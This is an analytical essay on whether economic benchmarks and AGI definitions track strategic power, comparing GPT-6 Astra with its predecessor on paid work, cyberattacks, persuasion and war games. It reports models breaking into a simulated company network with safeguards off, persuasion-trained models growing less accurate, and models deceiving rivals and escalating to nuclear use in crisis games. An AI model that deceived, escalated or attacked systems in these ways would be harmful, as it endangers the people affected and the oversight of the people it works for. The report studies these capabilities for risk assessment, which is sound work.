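Market weights would be a good guide to power if the AI models that did best at paid work were always the best at hacking, persuasion and strategy too. This was not true of the invented systems A and B, but it might be true of real models.

### A common factor

Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 when both benchmarks belonged to the same category, such as maths, and 0.68 when they belonged to different categories.

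Even with a correlation of 0.68, two benchmarks will rank a random pair of models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time, if scores roughly follow a bell curve.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for a hidden factor that would explain why benchmark scores move together. The analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard in July 2026. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Four of the benchmarks, including a version of GDPval, test economic work, but they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. A simple average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in scores on the economic ones.

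*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a very similar result. One factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, which runs the leaderboard Zhu used, so the two results are not fully independent.

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, because almost any 2026 model beats almost any 2023 model at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half the variation in the common factor. Adjusting the scores for date cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out no change.

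A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a separate quirk with a variance of 1. If general ability has variance V, the correlation between the tests is

V / (V + 1)

Across many years of models, V might be 9. The correlation would then be 0.9, and two randomly chosen models would swap order 14% of the time. Among models released within the same few months, V might be only 1. The same tests would then have a correlation of 0.5, and two randomly chosen models would swap order 33% of the time.

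The lower figure is more relevant to power, because rivals usually have models of about the same age. A government deciding whether to fear another country's AI learns little from knowing that both countries' models have improved over the past three years.

Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover economic tasks, academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. None of them tests hacking, persuasion or military planning, so they can show that economic and academic scores rise together, but not that strategic abilities rise with them.

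### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single component explains about half the variance in the scores behind the group's capability index. The essay gives two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one.

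Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent one in a second, much smaller component of the scores. Models score highly on this component if they are good at acting as agents but less good at vision and maths. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that the company's priorities shaped what its models were good at.

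If economic and strategic abilities are deeply linked, a company that only wants to sell better office software will also end up with a model that is better at hacking. If the link is contingent, models will get better at hacking only if somebody works on it, so a government could have strategic AI much better or much worse than its country's commercial AI.

For hacking, there is some support for the deep explanation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated cyberattacks earlier in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming.

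### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

The launch of GPT-6 Astra prompted OpenAI's president to talk of an "AGI era". Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are useful to compare because many of the same tests cover both. On GDPval-AA v2, an independent adaptation of GDPval, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that deficit would be expected to win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons.

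By contrast, Astra scored much higher than Sol at attacking software. OpenAI built a test from software flaws discovered between June and August 2026 and measured how often each model could turn them into working attacks. With safeguards off, Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time and Astra 39.0%. On an older set of flaws, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%. OpenAI built the newer test because the models might have seen the older flaws in training.

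OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this harm-based threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

One measure of economically valuable work fell slightly while a measure of strategic ability rose sevenfold. The contrast is much less clear on other tests. The next table uses scores from OpenAI's launch announcement. Its last column compares the odds of success (successes per failure), which is fairer than subtracting percentages when the starting points differ so much.

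| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid work** | | | |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| Database migration | 42.7% | 63.9% | 2.4 |
| Data science | 30.5% | 40.9% | 1.6 |
| Design | 47.4% | 50.0% | 1.1 |
| **Cybersecurity** | | | |
| Attacks using recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
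| ExploitGym (attacks using known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |

Astra scored higher than Sol on every test in the table. The biggest gains were in cybersecurity, but the gains on economic and strategic tests overlap, and the AutomationBench score rose more than the ExploitGym score. On AA-Briefcase, which tests models on office projects that would last several weeks, Artificial Analysis found a gain of about 90 Elo points, which means Astra would beat Sol about 63% of the time.

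The size of a gain also depends on who runs the test. In Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, the score rose only from 60% to 69%.

Outside testers also found a large rise in cyber ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges, the highest level.

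### Could one ability explain such uneven gains?

Uneven gains don't rule out a common factor. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its position on the group's capability index. A curve of this kind has the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(g − d)))

Here P is the chance of success, g is the model's general ability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and k determines how steep the curve is. If g rises by 4 points, the odds of success are multiplied by e^(4k), which is about 11 when k is 0.6 and about 1.5 when k is 0.1. These values of k are invented, but the four-point rise is the one Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, from 162 on the index for Sol to 166 for Astra.

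One general improvement could therefore produce both the sudden jump in attacks using recent flaws and the modest gain on SEC-Bench Pro. Paid-work scores would then be an unreliable warning. Even if every ability depended on the same factor, a model could go from rarely to often succeeding at a dangerous task while its average score for office work hardly changed.

However, a rise in general ability cannot explain why Astra's GDPval-AA score fell, so there must be another cause. Astra took 24 working steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have stopped polishing its work sooner. Weaker presentation may also have lowered the score, since GDPval's tasks mostly end in a finished document. On AA-Briefcase, Astra did worse than Sol at presentation but better at analysis. The fall is therefore weak evidence that Astra is worse at the underlying work.

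OpenAI's launch tables give scores for professional work, coding, science and cybersecurity, but not for the original GDPval, a test OpenAI created. A GDPval score could have helped settle this question, and OpenAI gives no reason for leaving it out.

### How much the weights matter between rivals

OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives scores from version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. By coincidence, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version with 4.2 the day after the launch. The new version added AA-Briefcase and a test of reasoning over long documents, removed a science test that models had mastered, and gave more weight to private test questions.

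| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |

Astra went from level with Sol to six points ahead of it, and from well behind Fable 5.1 to level with it. Some of the change may come from better grading, which Artificial Analysis introduced at the same time. But the models were the same, and all of these benchmarks measure fairly ordinary professional and academic work, so adding strategic tasks could easily cause larger changes. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GDPval-AA from the index.

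Rankings of current models also vary by field. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on Epoch AI's maths index but only 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 has 167. The pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall on a new test of eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering.

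A company's newer models usually outperform its older ones on most measures. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on that index. The newer model was also better at hacking.

### A simulated company network

The clearest evidence comes from Zero Energy, a network AISI built to be its hardest cyber test. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no weak route in for models to find. AISI spent five months on it with help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

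According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took control of the protected research systems in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
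| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as low as 78%. Even so, the increase from Sol's zero successes is far too large to be luck. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to resist attack for much longer.

The conditions made the models' job easier in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

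- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons.
- A configuration error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended.

The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. But AISI thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. It is hard to say how the models would do against a large company whose staff were watching for them.

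The $168 cost is less than half of $391, the average value of a GDPval task, but $168 is the cost of running a model and $391 is what a professional would earn for the work. Comparing running costs alone, GPT-6 Astra's median break-in cost about 130 times as much as a task on Artificial Analysis' index, which cost $3.26 at the model's highest setting.

Neither comparison is very informative about consequences. A mistake in a GDPval spreadsheet might cost a client a few thousand dollars, while control of a company's research systems could let a rival steal years of work. Weighted by what it cost to run, the break-in would count for less than half as much as the average GDPval task, but it could count for thousands of times as much if weighted by what the victim would pay to prevent it.

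### Political persuasion

Persuasion shows a different pattern from hacking. A typical experiment randomly assigns some people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a position and others to do something unrelated, then compares their opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used four models from different companies and two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. It recruited people online in August 2025 for its first study. On immigration, it also showed one group a short video of a human advocate for comparison with the chatbots.

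The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects. If an ordinary chatbot moved opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% improvement would raise that to about 12.

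For persuasion, the link between economic and strategic ability looks more contingent. A party that wanted a persuasive AI might do better to train a mediocre model for persuasion than to buy the best general one, so a ranking by paid work could be a poor guide to which party had the more persuasive AI.

Persuasion may even conflict with good professional work. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims by the models and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An accountant or a nurse who became more convincing but less accurate would be worse at the job. Training a model to win votes could therefore lower its score on a test like GDPval, although nobody seems to have measured this directly.

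These experiments do not show that AI can decide elections. The participants had agreed to take part, but many voters would leave a conversation if a chatbot started to argue about immigration. A change of opinion measured straight after a conversation may fade before polling day, and in a real campaign the other side would have chatbots too. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show whether Astra is more persuasive than Sol.

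### Simulated crises

There is much less research on language models as political and military leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country and interact for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear strikes. All five models tested tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

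In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the players. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices, which suggests that it was not really reasoning about the people it was supposed to represent.

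Newer models are more skilled at war games, but not obviously more restrained. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and predict each other's moves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

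GPT-5.2's change of behaviour makes it hard to measure strategic ability with a single score. Testers would consider it a restrained leader if they ran only open-ended games, but a dangerous one if they set deadlines. Most crises also have no agreed right answer. Experts still disagree, for example, about whether American leaders handled the Cuban missile crisis well.

All three studies measure what models tend to do more than how well they do it, and none includes a model from the second half of 2026. They therefore cannot show whether models' military judgement has improved along with their office work. So far, hacking is the only strategic ability with good evidence of rapid improvement in the newest models.

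### Attackers, defenders and access

Even a real rise in hacking ability does not translate directly into power, because defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to look for faults in its own cloud systems. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In November 2026, the head of the NCSC said AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, a core part of much of the world's software, had received more than a thousand such fixes in a month.

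The NCSC still expects attackers to benefit more at first. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A defender that lets an AI system change a hospital's network has to worry about breaking it, which isn't a concern for an attacker. At that point, nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of fixes.

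The NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none exploited a new kind of weakness. The attackers mostly combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They benefited from low prices and the ability to attack many targets at once, so the models with the best test scores may not be the ones causing most of the damage.

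Economic and strategic abilities also differ in who can use them. Ordinary customers who bought Astra got most of its economic ability but much less of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anyone with a paid subscription could use it for spreadsheets soon after its launch, but OpenAI trained the public version to refuse advanced offensive work, such as building attacks on known flaws. OpenAI planned to loosen these limits for defenders through a separate programme. The cyber scores are for a version without those safeguards, which OpenAI and a few testers could use.

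## Would another definition of general AI track power better?

An economic score can miss a change that matters for power, as GPT-6 Astra's jump in hacking ability showed. Other definitions of AGI don't depend on market value, and one of them might track power better. To do so, it would have to give a high score to a system that could help its owner prevail over opponents, and a low score to one that couldn't.

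Mark Gubrud, the first person to use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), included military uses in his definition. His 1997 paper on military technologies described AI that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions, and only Gubrud's mentions the military. But his definition requires a system to be useful almost everywhere, so an AI that could only break into networks would not be AGI, however much power it gave its owner.

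### Cognitive profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. They leave out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They separately define some kinds of "strategically relevant AI" that could arrive before or after AGI. For example, "pandemic AI" could engineer new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI" could run complex campaigns against power grids or financial systems. They don't intend the AGI score to measure such abilities.

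The definition's marking scheme would make it a poor measure of power. Scientific knowledge is worth two points out of 100, and a system gets both if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. A system that also knew more about viruses than any virologist would still get two points. This cap makes sense for a comparison with an educated adult, but power often comes from being better than everyone else at something, and the score stops rising long before that.

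Google DeepMind's levels of AGI go up to superhuman performance, but a general system's level depends on how well it does at most cognitive tasks, so a huge improvement in hacking alone would not change it. Morris and her co-authors, who proposed the levels, suggest that developers also document which skills are at which level. They warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, since strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

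Google DeepMind's later framework comes closer to measuring power. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, including social cognition, which covers negotiation, deception and persuasion. It proposes reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

The system would be compared with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Few of them would have negotiated a treaty or commanded troops. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 1% chance of including anyone who ranks in the top 1 in 100,000 at a given skill. A system could therefore beat the whole sample at negotiation and still lose to a good diplomat. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

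They also report large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, so the faculty most relevant to politics is one of the hardest to score. They add that researchers still need to show how much each faculty matters for real tasks. For now, a cognitive profile, like a GDPval score, is more useful for ruling out power than for detecting it.

### Learning new skills

Chollet's 2019 paper, mentioned in the section on weighted tasks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on his ideas, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

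This approach is attractive as a way to track power because the tasks that win conflicts keep changing, and a system that learns quickly could master the new ones. Some strategic situations also offer little practice, so it is important to learn from few attempts.

ARC Prize's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize counts how many actions this takes and compares the number with results from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

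OpenAI then reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports only 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The set-up behind the 99.9% also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the standard set-up allows fair comparisons between companies and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's tools.

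With those tools, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So at its highest effort setting, it learned more efficiently than most people, at least in these games.

ARC-AGI-3 scores and hacking ability jumped at the same time. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's launch table and was also far worse than Astra at attacking recent software flaws. For this pair of models, ARC-AGI-3 tracked hacking ability better than the version of GDPval on which Astra's score fell. But GPT-5.5, which scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, had already matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking, in the AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests. A low score on a test of learning therefore doesn't prove that a system is harmless, because its developer may already have trained it in a dangerous skill.

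A high score doesn't prove much about power either. One of the games has guards and moving patrols, but they follow fixed rules, whereas a human enemy would study the player and change tactics. ARC Prize acknowledges that the test lacks real-world complexity and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures only "a very specific part of AGI".

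Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI but keep the emphasis on learning. They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in human ability. The word "important" again raises the problem of how to weight tasks, since a hospital and an army would list very different ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems tend to beat general ones because they don't have to spread their resources over unrelated tasks. If so, the AI that gives its owner the greatest advantage could be a specialist that no measure of generality would identify.

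### Giving up the AGI threshold

Another option is to stop asking whether a system is AGI. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once a bomb exploded, nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics almost immediately. They think no level of AI capability will be as easy to recognise or have such immediate effects, so businesses and governments should carry on as before if a company announces that it has built AGI.

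They find OpenAI's definition potentially useful, because AI that outperformed everyone at most paid work would certainly matter. But they call it a "category error" to test for this in a laboratory. However capable an AI is, it can't outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run large experiments on people. On this view, whether an AI meets the definition depends on the world around it as well as on the AI itself.

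Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a lead of a few months in AI would give one country lasting dominance, since the knowledge spreads quickly and putting AI to use takes much longer. This may be right about economic strength, but it is less convincing about cyberattacks, because Astra did far better than its predecessor on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network. An attacker who is one model ahead could steal a great deal before the rival catches up.

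We could give up the AGI threshold and still keep others. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems for AI that can improve itself, and they point out that a system could reach AGI without this ability, or have the ability without being AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing one vague research goal with several specific ones. A goal such as finding flaws in hospital software makes it much easier to ask who might misuse the result.

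Sam Altman also seems ready to drop the term AGI. He called it an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the launch of Astra, Information Age reports. Walsh agreed with the description but said that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The term is harder to abandon where a law or contract already uses it. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can settle a legal question that depends on the term until someone sets its definition, and that the public should be able to contest and revise that definition. New laws could avoid the problem by naming particular abilities instead.

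### Penalising uneven ability

Instead of changing the tasks, a tester could change how their scores combine. In an ordinary average, a very good score makes up for a very bad one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a stricter method, based on the generalised mean:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, Mₚ approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls without limit, Mₚ approaches the lowest score. The coherence measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

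The effect on real models is large. GPT-5 falls from 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57%) to 24%, mostly because it scored zero for storing new memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That figure is rather arbitrary, because with ten domains, a replacement a thousand times larger would double it.

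The next table applies these methods to the invented systems A and B. It adds a system C, which has A's scores in reverse: 0.1 for office work, 0.1 for engineering, 0.9 for network intrusion and 0.8 for organising people against opposition.

| Way of combining the four scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Geometric mean | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
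| Coherence measure | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Highest strategic score | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The coherence measure puts B well ahead of A, as power weights did. The agreement is a coincidence, because B scores well on coherence for being fairly good at everything. The measure gives identical scores to A, a competent office worker, and C, a skilled hacker and political organiser. A system that was excellent at hacking and hopeless at everything else would score lower than either of them.

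*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each kind of ability separately, using a system's lowest result across the tests of that kind. A system reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold for every kind. This rule is sensible for an employer, who needs to know that a system won't fail when the work changes slightly, but it is wrong for detecting danger, because an attacker can use whatever method works best. Someone trying to win at ARC-AGI-3 would choose the set-up that gave Astra 99.9% over the one that gave it 62.7%.

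### Why risk assessment needs the highest score

Only the bottom row of the table distinguishes A from C. The highest score over a set of dangerous tasks suits risk assessment because one ability, such as breaking into a bank's network, can be enough to do serious harm.

Adding tasks also cannot lower a maximum. If a tester added six household tasks and C failed them all, its ordinary average would fall from 0.48 to 0.19, but its highest strategic score would still be 0.9 and it would be just as dangerous. Developers' harm thresholds work in a similar way.

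This method has two drawbacks. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a safe system has crossed the threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so testers would need to repeat any test with a worrying result. Scores on different tests also aren't comparable. A score of 0.9 on a quiz about computer security means much less than 0.9 against a well-defended network, so each test needs its own threshold.

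Some routes to power require several abilities at once. An invasion needs good planning, military intelligence and supplies, and the weakest of these may decide the result. Judging a system by its highest score would then exaggerate the threat. But other people or AI systems can often provide what is missing. For example, a hacking system that writes clumsy ransom notes could get better ones from a language model.

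### Separate scores for work and power

A tester who wants to inform people about both jobs and power could report separate scores for each. One group of scores would cover paid work, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do. Another would cover strategic tasks such as network intrusion, persuasion and military planning, with a threshold for each task. The tester wouldn't have to decide how much bookkeeping should count relative to hacking. A government worried about an invasion could check the military planning score, and a party worried about propaganda could check the persuasion score.

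This would extend the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, who advise reporting a system's whole cognitive profile because the total score can be misleading. OpenAI puts Astra's professional and cybersecurity scores in separate tables, and Astra's "Critical" rating depends only on cyber risk. But the launch tables have no scores for political persuasion or military planning, so readers can't tell whether Astra improved at either.

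Someone would still have to choose which strategic tasks to include, and there are no agreed weights for how much each task contributes to power. Researchers don't agree on weights for intelligence either. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting ten cognitive domains equally, partly because a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential. He suggests weighting each domain by how central it is to human intelligence. Yet his illustrative weights give memory storage only 7%, less than the 10% it gets under equal weighting. They would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, even though the model scored zero for memory storage.

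Secrecy is a harder problem, because a public score might leave out the most realistic tests. Independent auditors could check secret tests and publish only the level a system reached, but outsiders would have to trust the auditors.

Scores against live opponents are hard to compare over time. If testers rate systems by how often they beat one another, and all the systems improve equally, the ratings stay the same even though the systems may have become far more dangerous to people who don't have one. Testers could measure this change by keeping a fixed set of older opponents, including human teams. These opponents would eventually become too easy to beat, so testers would need new ones and enough matches to link the old scale to the new one.

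Publishing can also do harm. Someone might learn how to design a pathogen from a detailed test of whether AI can do it. Criminals could use a ranking of freely downloadable models by hacking ability to choose one. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful. With a benchmark for deception or propaganda, the harm would come from developers building systems that really were good at these things. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private so that models can't learn them in advance, and for dangerous abilities this would also keep the questions from people who might misuse them. Testers could still announce that a system had crossed a threshold without saying how.

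Defenders of economic definitions can reply that one number is much easier to understand. METR cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that true AGI means 10% economic growth. A voter or a minister can grasp that without knowing about AI tests. A single figure also prevents selective quotation, such as a company with twenty scores advertising only the three best. Growth and wage figures come from official statistics, which neither AI companies nor their critics control. A claim about military skill based on a secret test would be much easier to dispute.

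This is a good argument for publishing an economic figure, though such figures are less reliable than they look. Growth statistics arrive late, and scores on paid work depend on which jobs the test includes and how it weights them. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that even the phrase "economically valuable work" contains "a value judgement".

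A two-line report could meet much of the demand for simplicity. The first line could give one figure for paid work, and the second could name the most serious strategic threshold the system had crossed. An employer could use the first line and ignore the second. A defence ministry would need more detail than either line provides, but it could use the second to decide what to investigate.
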